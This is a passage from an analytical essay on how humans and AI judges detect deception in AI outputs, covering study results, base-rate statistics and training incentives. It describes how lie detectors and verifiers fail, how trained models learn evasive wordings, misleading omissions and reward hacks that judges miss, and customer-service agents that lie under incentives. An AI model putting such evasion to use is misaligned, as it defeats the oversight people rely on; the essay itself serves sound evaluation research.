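These experiments differ in what people had to judge, and most did not ask about an AI system's honesty at all:

| Experiment | What people judged | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Whether a headline was true | Persuasion by false feedback |
| Costello and colleagues | Whether a conspiracy theory was true, and how good and unbiased the AI's arguments were | Persuasion, with indirect signs of suspicion |
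| Wen and colleagues | Whether an answer or program was correct | Missed errors |
| Experiment quoted by Marginal Revolution | How accurate a statement was | Trust in accuracy, by source |
| *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* | Whether a person was telling the truth | Reliance on an AI judge |

None of the five papers directly measures truth bias towards an AI speaker. To do that, researchers would need to take a set of honest and deceptive outputs, labelled using a stated test, and ask people which were deceptive. They could then calculate T, L and the share of outputs people judged honest, as in research on human lies.

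Studies should let readers label an AI output an "honest mistake" as well as "honest and correct" or "deceptive". With only the last two options, a reader who finds an error might choose "deceptive" even if she doesn't think the system knew better. She would then appear to be good at detecting lies when she had only checked the facts. The outputs should also include honest mistakes, so that researchers can see whether she confuses them with deception.

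A second group should use the same outputs for a practical task without being told anything about honesty, then list the thoughts they had. This would test the truth-default itself. If these readers seldom thought about deception but often wondered whether an answer was accurate, the presumption of honesty would carry over to AI but the presumption of accuracy would not. A third group could read the same outputs under a human author's name. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the AI label makes people think of deception or only of mistakes.

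## How AI models judge honesty

AI systems produce far more text than people can check, so developers use other AI models to judge much of it. For example, OpenAI's estimates of deception in ChatGPT depend on GPT-5 Thinking's judgments. A judge biased towards either "honest" or "lie" distorts such estimates.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 answers are deceptive. A judge with a T of 98% and an L of 12% would flag about 21 answers, while a judge with a T of 39% and an L of 80% would flag about 612. An evaluator who treated every flag as correct would report a deception rate of 2% with the first judge and 61% with the second. These T and L values come from GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the same hotel reviews in 2025.

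AI judges have other weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested them for 12 kinds of bias, such as sensitivity to an answer's length, and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several.

### Early models believed nearly everything

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people and language models made nearly 1,000 judgments about whether human statements were honest. People judged 59–64% of the statements honest, depending on the prompt, and the models judged 67–99% honest. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all long superseded.

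*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the models' average scores. With a neutral question, the models recognised 99.75% of truths and 1.05% of lies. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, they still recognised only 4.53% of lies. When it also gave the actual share of lies, they recognised 44.67% of lies, but the share of truths they recognised fell to 78%.

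Total accuracy rose from 51% with the neutral prompt to 61% with the prompt that gave the base rate. The models' ability to tell lies from truths improved only slightly, with d′ calculated from these averages rising from about 0.5 to 0.6. They already had some of this ability under the neutral prompt, but their extreme threshold kept it from showing in total accuracy.

Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 did not mention deception when nobody asked about it. This resembles the thought-listing results in people and has a similar weakness, because a model may leave out something it could have identified if asked. An evaluator who asks an AI judge only whether an answer is helpful should not expect the judge to point out dishonesty.

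### How the prompt changes the verdict

Barkett and colleagues gave eight newer models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked for a verdict on each under three prompts, making 4,800 verdicts. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another warned that the text might be deceptive, and the last stated that half of the texts were. Each cell shows T, then L:

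| Model | Neutral | Warning | Base rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 75%, 59% | 74%, 75% | 74%, 60% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96%, 7% | 98%, 8% | 85%, 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86%, 53% | 39%, 80% | 52%, 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95%, 10% | 80%, 42% | 81%, 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 10% | 98%, 12% | 97%, 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58%, 52% | 53%, 50% | 22%, 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92%, 33% | 74%, 43% | 61%, 50% |
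| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 44% | 54%, 47% | 55%, 50% |

The warning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as suspicious as it had previously been trusting. That shift in threshold alone would have left total accuracy almost the same, but accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%, so the model also seems to have become worse at telling fake reviews from real ones. The same warning hardly affected GPT-4.1 or o4-mini.

Telling models that half of the reviews were fake did not reliably lead them to call half of them fake. Compared with the warning, stating this base rate brought five models closer to an even split and moved three further away. GPT-3.5 Turbo called 78.5% of the reviews deceptive after being told the base rate. Barkett and colleagues did not test a low base rate, so their results don't show how these models would respond if told that 1% of answers were deceptive.

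Total accuracy can also understate the ability of a judge that rarely answers "lie". Under the neutral prompt, o3 was right 67% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 54.5%. GPT-4.1 answered "lie" for ten dishonest reviewers and one honest one, while o3 did so for 59 dishonest reviewers and 25 honest ones. Their d′ values are similar, at about 1.0 for GPT-4.1 and 0.9 for o3. GPT-4.1's value is imprecise because it depends on a single false accusation, but most of the gap in accuracy seems to come from how rarely GPT-4.1 answered "lie".

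### Does reasoning reduce truth bias?

Barkett and colleagues report an average truth bias of 59% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and 71% for the other models in the experiment. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning interrupts a tendency to believe.

The averages cover only three pairs of models, each pair from a single company, and exclude o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all eight models, truth bias is about 67% for the reasoning models and 64% for the others. In DeepSeek's pair, the reasoning model was more truth-biased under every prompt, which also contradicts the explanation. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause.

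They also call the combination of high T and low L sycophancy, meaning agreement with users at the expense of accuracy. But the prompts contained no user opinion for the model to agree with, and a threshold that favours "honest" would produce the same scores without any tendency to please users.

The reviews come from a public dataset released in 2011, so the models may have seen them during training. Barkett and colleagues think any effect of this was too small to measure. If it did have an effect, the models would probably do worse on new reviews.

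### A judge that suspects nearly everyone

AI judges can also be lie-biased. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model, judged recordings of people. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of statements honest and was right 57.7% of the time. But when interrogators asked people whether they had cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

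*Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University news release (Higley, 2025), reports that in one of the studies the model correctly judged 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It therefore judged 19.5% of honest people and 14.2% of liars to be truthful, barely distinguishing between the two groups. Perhaps the accusation of cheating made the model more likely to judge statements as lies, as Street's theory predicts for people who have only weak clues.

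The Park–Levine equation, A = (1 − b)T + bL, shows what would happen to these scores as lies became rarer. For the statements about friends, assuming that half were lies, the published averages imply a T of 79% and an L of 36%:

| Share of lies (b) | Accuracy with interrogation scores | Accuracy with scores for friends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 58% |
| 10% | 26% | 75% |
| 1% | 20% | 79% |

The two columns differ by only five points when half the statements are lies, but as lies become rarer, the lie-biased scores fall towards 19.5%, their accuracy on true statements (T).

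Markowitz and Levine observed such a collapse on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. The model was right only 15.9% of the time when the share of lies was realistic. The scores in the table cannot produce a figure that low at any base rate, so the model must have classified even fewer truths correctly in these interviews. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that the model was about 42.7% accurate on longer interviews. If half of those interviews were deceptive, a T of 10% and an L of 75% would explain that result. The same values would give about 16% accuracy if 9% of the interviews were deceptive.

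Having the model act as an FBI agent or a student did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. The type of statement mattered much more and changed the direction of the bias, so calling a model "truth-biased" means little without specifying the type of statement it judged.

### Newer models, human statements

The 2026 study by Markowitz and Levine that gave models theories of deception included two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models judged 700 human statements, half of them lies. Their average accuracy and average truth bias (58.3%) were both close to Bond and DePaulo's figures for people.

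The similarity in truth bias is partly a result of averaging. Every prompt described a theory, and truth bias depended heavily on which one, so a different selection of theories would have given a different average. The study therefore does not show how trusting these models are when the prompt describes no theory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most truth-biased of the four models.

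Theories could also mislead the models. On one set of interviews with students who denied cheating, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Accuracy was 32.4% with Burgoon and Buller's theory of interpersonal deception, and adding passages from the theory's main publications lowered it to 28.8%. With equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy this low means that the models classified more lies than truths as honest. Levine doubted that distrust could push human judges below chance, but an AI model that applies the same misleading sign to every interview may be more likely to fall that low.

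Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for judging honesty when they lacked good evidence, but did not give them better evidence. An evaluator who adds advice about deception to an AI judge's prompt could similarly change the judge's threshold for calling something deceptive and mistake the change for an improvement.

### Lies written by AI models

The experiments so far used human statements. Cadenza Labs' contest *Aletheia's Quest* (July 2026) tested detectors on answers from AI models that the organisers had induced to lie in various ways. One part let detectors use the conversation, further questions to the suspect model and a small AI judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. The suspect models had three to 13 times as many parameters as the judge.

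EleutherAI, a research group that took part, reports the results for the contest's simple AI judge and for its own method on two sets of answers called Iris and Notus. These are averages over three families of suspect models:

| | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, AUROC | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Simple judge, balanced accuracy | 82% | 54% |
| EleutherAI's method, AUROC | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's method, balanced accuracy | 90% | 76% |

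AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of T and L. AUROC measures how well the scores separate lies from honest answers across all thresholds, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold the detector uses.

The simple judge's results on Iris show why AUROC and balanced accuracy are both useful. If its scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 89% at the best threshold. The judge achieved 82%, so a badly placed threshold probably caused some of its mistakes. On Notus, its AUROC was close to chance, so changing the threshold could hardly have helped.

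EleutherAI's method breaks the judgment into smaller tasks:

1. The judge answers the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect's answer.
2. It rewrites the suspect's answer as a list of factual claims, leaving out emphasis and hedging.
3. It decides whether the answer is honest or deceptive, after a prompt that describes the suspect as potentially deceptive.
4. It repeats the decision with the two options in reverse order, to reduce any preference for the option that comes first.

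The improvement on Notus shows that a small model can detect many more AI-written lies with a better procedure. But EleutherAI does not report T and L separately, so the results do not show whether either judge was truth-biased or lie-biased. It is also hard to say why the simple judge failed on Notus, because the contestants did not know what it contained.

### Knowing what the suspect knows

The second step of EleutherAI's method removes most signs of a speaker's manner, and the judge mainly compares claims with its own knowledge. In the standard human experiment, by contrast, judges usually cannot check whether a stranger's story is true.

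EleutherAI tested how much such knowledge could help a judge. Its researchers found 60 trivia questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it got wrong every time. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologised and said it didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the 60 questions the model could answer, but a judge couldn't tell which ones those were from the reply's wording.

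Three AI judges detected lies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, at about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if the judge knows an answer, the suspect model probably does too. After the researchers controlled for what the judge knew, it spotted lies no better than chance.

This method depends on the two models having similar knowledge. A judge with much more knowledge than the suspect may label the suspect's honest mistakes as lies, while a judge with less may miss lies about facts that only the suspect has learned. Giving a stronger judge the correct answers could therefore make it better at finding errors but worse at distinguishing them from deception.

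EleutherAI adds to this risk by prompting the judge to call an answer deceptive if it confidently states even one falsehood. That rule works well when most falsehoods are lies, as they probably were in this contest. But in ordinary use, a model might give 50 honestly mistaken answers for every 10 deceptive ones. A judge that caught every falsehood would then label all 60 deceptive, though 50 were honest mistakes.

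### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

In a talk described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, Chris Cundy of the research organisation FAR.AI argued that a model used to check another model's outputs must be at least as capable as the model being judged. He added that the judge cannot use knowledge that the other model has but does not express.

In the contest, a small judge caught many lies by much larger models, which seems to contradict him. But many of the lies in the development data were about simple facts, and some were absurd, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. A judge can catch lies like these without matching the suspect's overall ability. EleutherAI itself doubts that a weaker judge would catch a stronger model misrepresenting how it weighed complicated evidence.

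A stronger judge may also help with simpler lies. In the first week, another team's entry scored 0.90 in balanced accuracy, compared with 0.71 for EleutherAI, but the organisers later disqualified it because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. The teams may also have used different methods, so this result is only suggestive.

### Omissions and evidence

Judges that look for false claims can miss an answer that misleads by leaving something out. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared two prompts for an AI judge on 200 answers from a small Llama model trained under pressure to deceive. The judge labelled 57.5% of the answers deceptive when the prompt allowed two verdicts and 74.0% when it allowed three. A human annotator agreed with the three-verdict label in 28 of the 33 cases where the two prompts led to different labels.

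The suspect model often played down a problem, changed the subject to something positive or left out its own responsibility. With the two-verdict prompt, the judge frequently accepted such answers. The more suspicious prompt seems to have caught more deception with few false alarms, unlike a simple change in threshold. But one person settled the disagreements by labeling the answers, and the comparison does not show how the prompts would perform on mostly honest answers.

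A judge with access to records can check an answer against them rather than rely only on its impression. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which 18 AI models act as customer-service agents with a financial reason to deny customers what the company owes them. The researchers first confirm that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. Another AI model plays the customer and can look up the company's policy and the customer's record.

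The researchers set the customer's initial trust to high, medium or low. A more trusting customer is less likely to check a claim, although the same records are available. Catching a lie lowers the customer's trust, and honest interactions gradually restore it. This resembles Levine's sequence from belief to suspicion, but the researchers programmed it, so it is not evidence that AI models presume honesty on their own.

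A separate judge, GPT-5.1, compares each conversation with the records and then labels it. The test counts a lie only if the judge can quote the false claim exactly. This prevents the judge from inventing a claim that the agent never made, but it also means that the test, like MASK, doesn't count misleading omissions.

### What can be inferred about current judges

A judge's score is also only as reliable as the labels on the messages it judged. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute found that models that researchers trained to lie often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If such a model believes its false statement, a judge that answers "honest" is right, but the test marks it wrong. This makes earlier reports of both good and bad detectors hard to interpret.

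Cooney and colleagues built 13 reasoning models and used each model's written reasoning to confirm that it held the belief it was hiding. A judge that reads this reasoning performed best of the detectors they tested, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *New testbeds reveal limitations of AI lie detectors*. But confirming beliefs this way favours such a judge, because it guarantees that the reasoning contains the evidence. The result may not carry over to a model that also keeps its knowledge out of its reasoning.

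The older experiments give good reason to expect that a current judge's leaning will depend on its prompt and on what it judges, but they are little help in predicting its T or L. More capable models might distinguish lies from truths better, as the contest suggests for factual lies, but their threshold could still be unsuitable. None of these studies reports T and L for a 2026 model judging AI outputs that are almost all honest.

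Small tests cannot establish those figures either. In its neutral test, GPT-4.1 wrongly labeled one of 100 honest reviewers as dishonest, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. To narrow that range substantially, an evaluator would need thousands of answers known to be honest, from the same kind of work and judged with the same prompt.

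## What a verdict is worth when deception is rare

An evaluator who receives a "lie" verdict on an AI output wants to know how likely the output is to be deceptive. This is the verdict's predictive value, the probability that a verdict is right given that the judge has reached it. For a "lie" verdict, it is the share of flagged outputs that are lies, whereas lie accuracy (L) is the share of lies that the judge flags. Predictive value depends on L, truth accuracy (T) and the base rate of lies (b).

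### Two predictive values

A judge flags a share L of the lies and a share 1 − T of the honest messages. Flagged lies therefore make up bL of all messages, and flagged honest messages make up (1 − b)(1 − T). By Bayes' rule, the predictive value of a "lie" verdict is

bL / [bL + (1 − b)(1 − T)],

and the predictive value of an "honest" verdict is

(1 − b)T / [(1 − b)T + b(1 − L)].

Suppose a judge assesses 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are deceptive, with the average T of 61% and L of 47% that Bond and DePaulo found for people:

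| | Judge answers "honest" | Judge answers "lie" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest output | 6,039 | 3,861 | 9,900 |
| Deceptive output | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Total | 6,092 | 3,908 | 10,000 |

Only 47 of the 3,908 "lie" verdicts (1.2%) are right. Since 1% of all the outputs are deceptive, a "lie" verdict adds almost no information. An "honest" verdict raises the evaluator's confidence that an output is honest from 99% to 99.1%. If half of the outputs were deceptive, the same judge's "lie" verdicts would be right 55% of the time.

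The likelihood ratio of a flag shows why it is such weak evidence. The judge flags 47% of lies and 39% of honest outputs, so a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by only 0.47/0.39, or 1.2. A much better judge, with a T of 99% and an L of 90%, would multiply them by 90. This table compares the two judges on 10,000 outputs:

| Judge | b | Lies caught | Honest outputs flagged | "Lie" verdicts that are right | "Honest" verdicts that are right |
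|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1% | 47 | 3,861 | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| Average person | 0.1% | about 5 | 3,896 | 0.12% | 99.91% |
| Much better judge | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 99.90% |
| Much better judge | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 99.99% |

Even the better judge's flags are right only about half the time when 1% of outputs are deceptive, and 8% of the time when 0.1% are. If the evaluator knows that a certain kind of output is deceptive more often, she should use that rate instead. For example, if 5% of coding reports were deceptive, the better judge's flags on them would be right 83% of the time.

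When lies are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of "lie" verdicts much more than catching more lies does. If 1% of outputs are lies, an average judge who improved to catching every lie but still flagged 39% of honest outputs would be right in 2.5% of her "lie" verdicts. If she still caught 47% of lies but flagged 1% of honest outputs, she would be right in 32% of those verdicts.

These calculations assume that T and L stay the same when lies become rare. But feedback could make a judge more reluctant to answer "lie", as in the visual search experiments. If she discriminates as weakly as the average person, this reluctance would barely change how often her "lie" verdicts are right, but she would miss many more lies. With a T of 86% and an L of 18%, about 1.3% of her "lie" verdicts would be right.

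### The burden on honest outputs

If investigating a flag takes ten minutes, checking all 3,908 in the first example would take about 650 hours and turn up 47 lies, or one for every 83 flags. Checking outputs at random would turn up one lie for every 100 checks, so using the average judge would save investigators only 17% of the work per lie. About half of the much better judge's flags would be lies.

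An organisation could avoid the investigation by withholding every flagged output. If an average judge did the flagging, users would lose 39% of the honest answers and still receive 53 of the 100 deceptive ones.

Investigators may also check flagged outputs less carefully after a long run of false alarms. If 82 of every 83 flagged outputs are honest, investigators have good reason to expect that the next one will be too. Less careful checking would mean that the whole process catches a smaller share of lies than the judge's L.

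### The evaluator who never suspects

An evaluator who reads all 10,000 outputs in the truth-default and accepts every one has a T of 100% and an L of zero. If 1% of the outputs are deceptive, she is right 99% of the time, but she would have given the same verdicts if half the outputs had been deceptive. The predictive value of her "honest" verdict is 1 − b, the same as the chance that an output she hasn't read is honest.

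An evaluator who is rarely suspicious can be much more useful than one who accepts everything. Suppose she flags 5% of deceptive outputs and 0.1% of honest ones, perhaps because she reacts only to blatant contradictions. If b is 1%, she would flag about 15 of the 10,000 outputs, and five of those would be deceptive, so her flags would be right a third of the time. Her total accuracy would still be slightly lower than that of the evaluator who accepts everything. Her not flagging an output is hardly any evidence that it is honest, because she also accepts 95% of deceptive outputs.

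### What a clean sample shows

An evaluator may check a sample of outputs, investigate every flag and find no deception. How much this tells her depends on how likely she was to find deception if there was any.

For each randomly chosen output, the chance that it is deceptive and that the judge flags it is bL. The chance of catching nothing in n outputs is (1 − bL)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/(bL). The number 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. The evaluator therefore needs roughly these sample sizes for a 95% chance of catching at least one lie:

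| Lie accuracy (L) | b = 1% | b = 0.1% | b = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 90% | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 47% | 640 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| 18% | 1,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 |

Investigators also have to confirm each flag before it counts as a catch. If T is 61% and b is 0.1%, a judge who reads 6,400 outputs would raise about 2,500 false alarms and correctly flag about three lies. If investigators recognised only 80% of the flagged lies, the evaluator would need about 8,000 outputs instead of 6,400 to confirm about three lies.

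Drug researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes their "rule of three": if none of n patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of such a result should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, how many patients they studied and for how long.

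For AI outputs, dividing by L accounts for how thoroughly the judge looked. After a clean sample, the upper limit on b is

3/(nL).

If a judge finds nothing in 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.3% for a judge who catches every lie, 0.64% for one who catches 47% and 6% for one who catches 5%. For an evaluator who never suspects anything, L is zero and there is no limit. The 95% means that if b were above the limit, the judge would find nothing in less than 5% of such samples. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence should replace the 3 with 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the study.

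The rule also applies to subgroups, which matters because deception may be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Suppose a clean sample contains 9,800 chat answers and 200 coding reports, and L is 47% for both. The limit is about 0.07% for the chat answers and 3.2% for the coding reports. Quoting only the overall limit of 0.06% would understate how much deception the coding reports could contain.

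An evaluator should be suspicious of a judge that flags nothing in a sample. A judge that normally flags 1% of honest outputs should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 of them. The chance of it raising none is about one in 23,000, so its threshold has probably changed or it has stopped working.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) tested how well an AI judge found defects in conversations with agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The paper's conclusion that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate is a little too strong if L really is 20%, since a clean sample of 15,000 outputs would still put an upper limit of 0.1% on the true rate. But L is an average, and the judge may never catch some kinds of deception. A clean sample of any size would put no limit on how common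 those are.

### Estimating the rate from unchecked flags

Evaluators might try to estimate b from the flag rate instead of investigating flags, using the correction for false alarms and missed lies described earlier. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, with a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in estimating T and L from a set of labelled examples.

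The correction divides by T + L − 1, also known as Youden's index, or J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when J is small. For the average person, J is only 0.08. When b is 1%, the average person would flag 39.08% of outputs. An evaluator who believed that this judge's false-alarm rate was 38% rather than 39% would estimate that 12% of the outputs were deceptive.

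Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point would take about 9,000 honest outputs. Even if T and L were known exactly, chance variation in a sample of 10,000 outputs would give the estimated deception rate a standard error of about six percentage points. An average human judge therefore cannot measure a deception rate of 1% this way, but investigators who confirm which flagged outputs are lies can at least count the ones the judge catches.

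### The incentive in training

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the AI system. Suppose an output earns a reward R if the judge accepts it and loses a penalty P if the judge flags it. The average payoffs are

honest output: TR − (1 − T)P

deceptive output: (1 − L)R − LP.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of honesty:

(T + L − 1)(R + P).

The average human judge gives honesty an advantage of 0.08(R + P). If R and P are both 1, an honest output earns 0.22 on average and a deceptive one earns 0.06. The very trusting judge, with a T of 86% and an L of 18%, would reduce the advantage to 0.04(R + P). A judge who accepts everything would eliminate it, since T + L − 1 would be zero. Truth bias can therefore weaken the incentive to be honest even if discrimination stays the same.

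The advantage does not depend on b, because it compares the rewards the system would get for an honest answer and a deceptive one in the same situation. But b does determine how the penalties are split between honest and deceptive outputs. When b is 1%, 98.8% of the average judge's penalties fall on honest outputs, and when b is 0.1%, 99.9% do. A developer who looked through the penalised outputs might conclude that the training was useless, even though it still slightly favoured honesty.

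If investigators had to confirm each flag before the system lost anything, honest outputs would never receive a penalty. T would in effect be 100%, and the advantage of honesty would rise from 0.08(R + P) to 0.47(R + P), even though the judge would catch no more lies than before.

This calculation assumes that:

- an accepted lie earns the same rating as an accepted honest answer;
- T and L stay the same throughout training;
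- the judge is equally likely to catch every kind of lie, and equally likely to accept every kind of honest answer.

The first assumption is doubtful because people may prefer a deceptive answer, such as one that falsely claims a task is finished. If an accepted lie brings an extra reward of G, the advantage of honesty falls by (1 − L)G. With the average human judge and R and P both equal to 1, a G of just over 0.3 is enough to make deception more rewarding than honesty.

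### Experiments with random mistakes

Most tests of this reasoning come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming. A "verifier", which may be a program or an AI model, rewards answers it judges correct. Here, T is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and L is the share of wrong answers it rejects, so the experiments concern errors rather than lies.

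Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same quantity, T + L − 1, from a mathematical model of training. It predicts that the system will improve if J is positive, drift if J is zero and get worse if J is negative. They then trained a small language model on Python problems while randomly changing some of the verifier's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the test problems on its first attempt. Averages over five runs were:

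| T | L | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The two rows with a J of 0.3 also suggest that a verifier that is too trusting trains a model slightly less well than one that is too suspicious. If this carries over to deception, a truth-biased judge trains a model less well than its J suggests.

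Rad and colleagues also found that b changes the speed of learning in their model, though not its direction. Their training method has the model write eight answers to each problem and rewards the ones that score above the group's average. If 1% of answers are deceptive, 92% of groups contain no deceptive answer, so differences in reward within them come from the judge's mistakes. Once bad answers are rare, each halving of their rate takes about twice as long as the last. Developers also often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, the theory predicts that some bad answers will remain however long training lasts.

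A low J slows training too. The theory implies that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, so a J of 0.08 would multiply it by about 12.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training still worked well when the verifier made many random mistakes. They randomly chose a share of the groups of answers and reversed all of the verifier's results in those groups. Reversing 20% of groups, which corresponds to a J of 0.6, lowered their main model's performance by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. Performance dropped substantially at 40%, where J is 0.2. The average human judge's J is only 0.08, so this result gives little reason to expect that training on such verdicts would work well.

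### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Real judges make systematic mistakes. They may miss one kind of lie every time, and a system in training can learn which kind they miss.

Suppose half of a system's lies are false statements, of which the judge catches 94%, and the other half are misleading omissions, which it never catches. L is still 47%, so honesty still has an average advantage of 0.08(R + P) over lying. But a misleading omission always earns R, while an honest answer has a 39% chance of a penalty, so omissions have an average advantage of 0.39(R + P) over honesty. This advantage comes from the false alarms, and would shrink to 0.01(R + P) if the judge flagged only 1% of honest outputs.

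Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic verifier mistakes on arithmetic problems by having the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's average error rate at the start did not predict which would happen.

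The outcome depended on how often the model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour went with correct answers. Behaviour that was rare and went with wrong answers usually faded. This is somewhat reassuring about rare deception, because a system may seldom produce the lies that its judge misses. However, the verifier in these tests still rewarded every correct answer. A judge who often penalises honest outputs gives a system a stronger incentive to tell lies that go undetected.

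False alarms that follow a pattern can also distort honest answers. Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer in English, and one model learned to solve the problems in Chinese. Similarly, if a judge mistakes admissions of uncertainty for evasion, a system may learn to stop admitting uncertainty.

Naturally occurring mistakes have given milder results in at least one study. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with test suites that wrongly accept some faulty code. J was positive, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any of three model families, as the theory predicts. But nearly half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in certain tasks. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than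 their rate. The evidence they reviewed is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

The closest test involving deception itself is Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They dropped the assumption that lies and honest answers earn the same ratings. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie their detector missed earned 2, and a lie it caught earned −1. If the detector catches a fraction L of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − L) − L, or 2 − 3L, so honesty should earn a higher reward whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies.

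Some models trained with detectors that initially caught more than half of the lies still ended up mostly lying. During training, these models had found wordings that the detector missed, so L changed. Other models became mostly honest. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the training method and how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. A positive incentive at the start of training therefore does not guarantee an honest model.

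### If the human averages do not apply

The figures of 1.2%, 6,400 outputs and 0.08(R + P) are based on averages from people who mostly watched strangers for less than a minute. A reviewer with a coding agent's logs might do far better, and one reading a polished answer on an unfamiliar subject might do worse. The formulas hold for any judge, human or AI, and some of their consequences do not depend on the judge's exact accuracy.

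For most flags to be right, a judge's false-alarm rate must be lower than the base rate of deception, b, even if the judge catches every lie. If b is 0.1%, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one honest output in 1,000. By the rule of three, it would have to clear at least 3,000 honest outputs without a false alarm to show that it meets this standard. Even a perfect judge would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs to have a 95% chance of finding any deception at that rate.

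Evaluators still need L to interpret a clean sample, and it is harder to measure than T because it requires outputs that are known to be deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack enough examples of strategic deception that they can confidently label. If an evaluator has 20 such examples and her judge catches 16, her estimate of L is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If the judge then finds nothing in 5,000 outputs, the upper limit on b could be from 0.06% to 0.11%, assuming the lies in those outputs are as easy to catch as her 20 examples.

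## Ways to catch more rare deception

An evaluator can try to catch more deceptive outputs by lowering the judge's threshold, giving the judge outputs that are more likely to be deceptive, or supplying better evidence. Lowering the threshold always causes more false alarms. Selecting outputs that are more likely to be deceptive makes each flag more likely to be right, but can miss lies in the outputs left out. Better evidence can raise lie accuracy (L) without lowering truth accuracy (T), but for some claims no better evidence exists.

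### Asking about honesty

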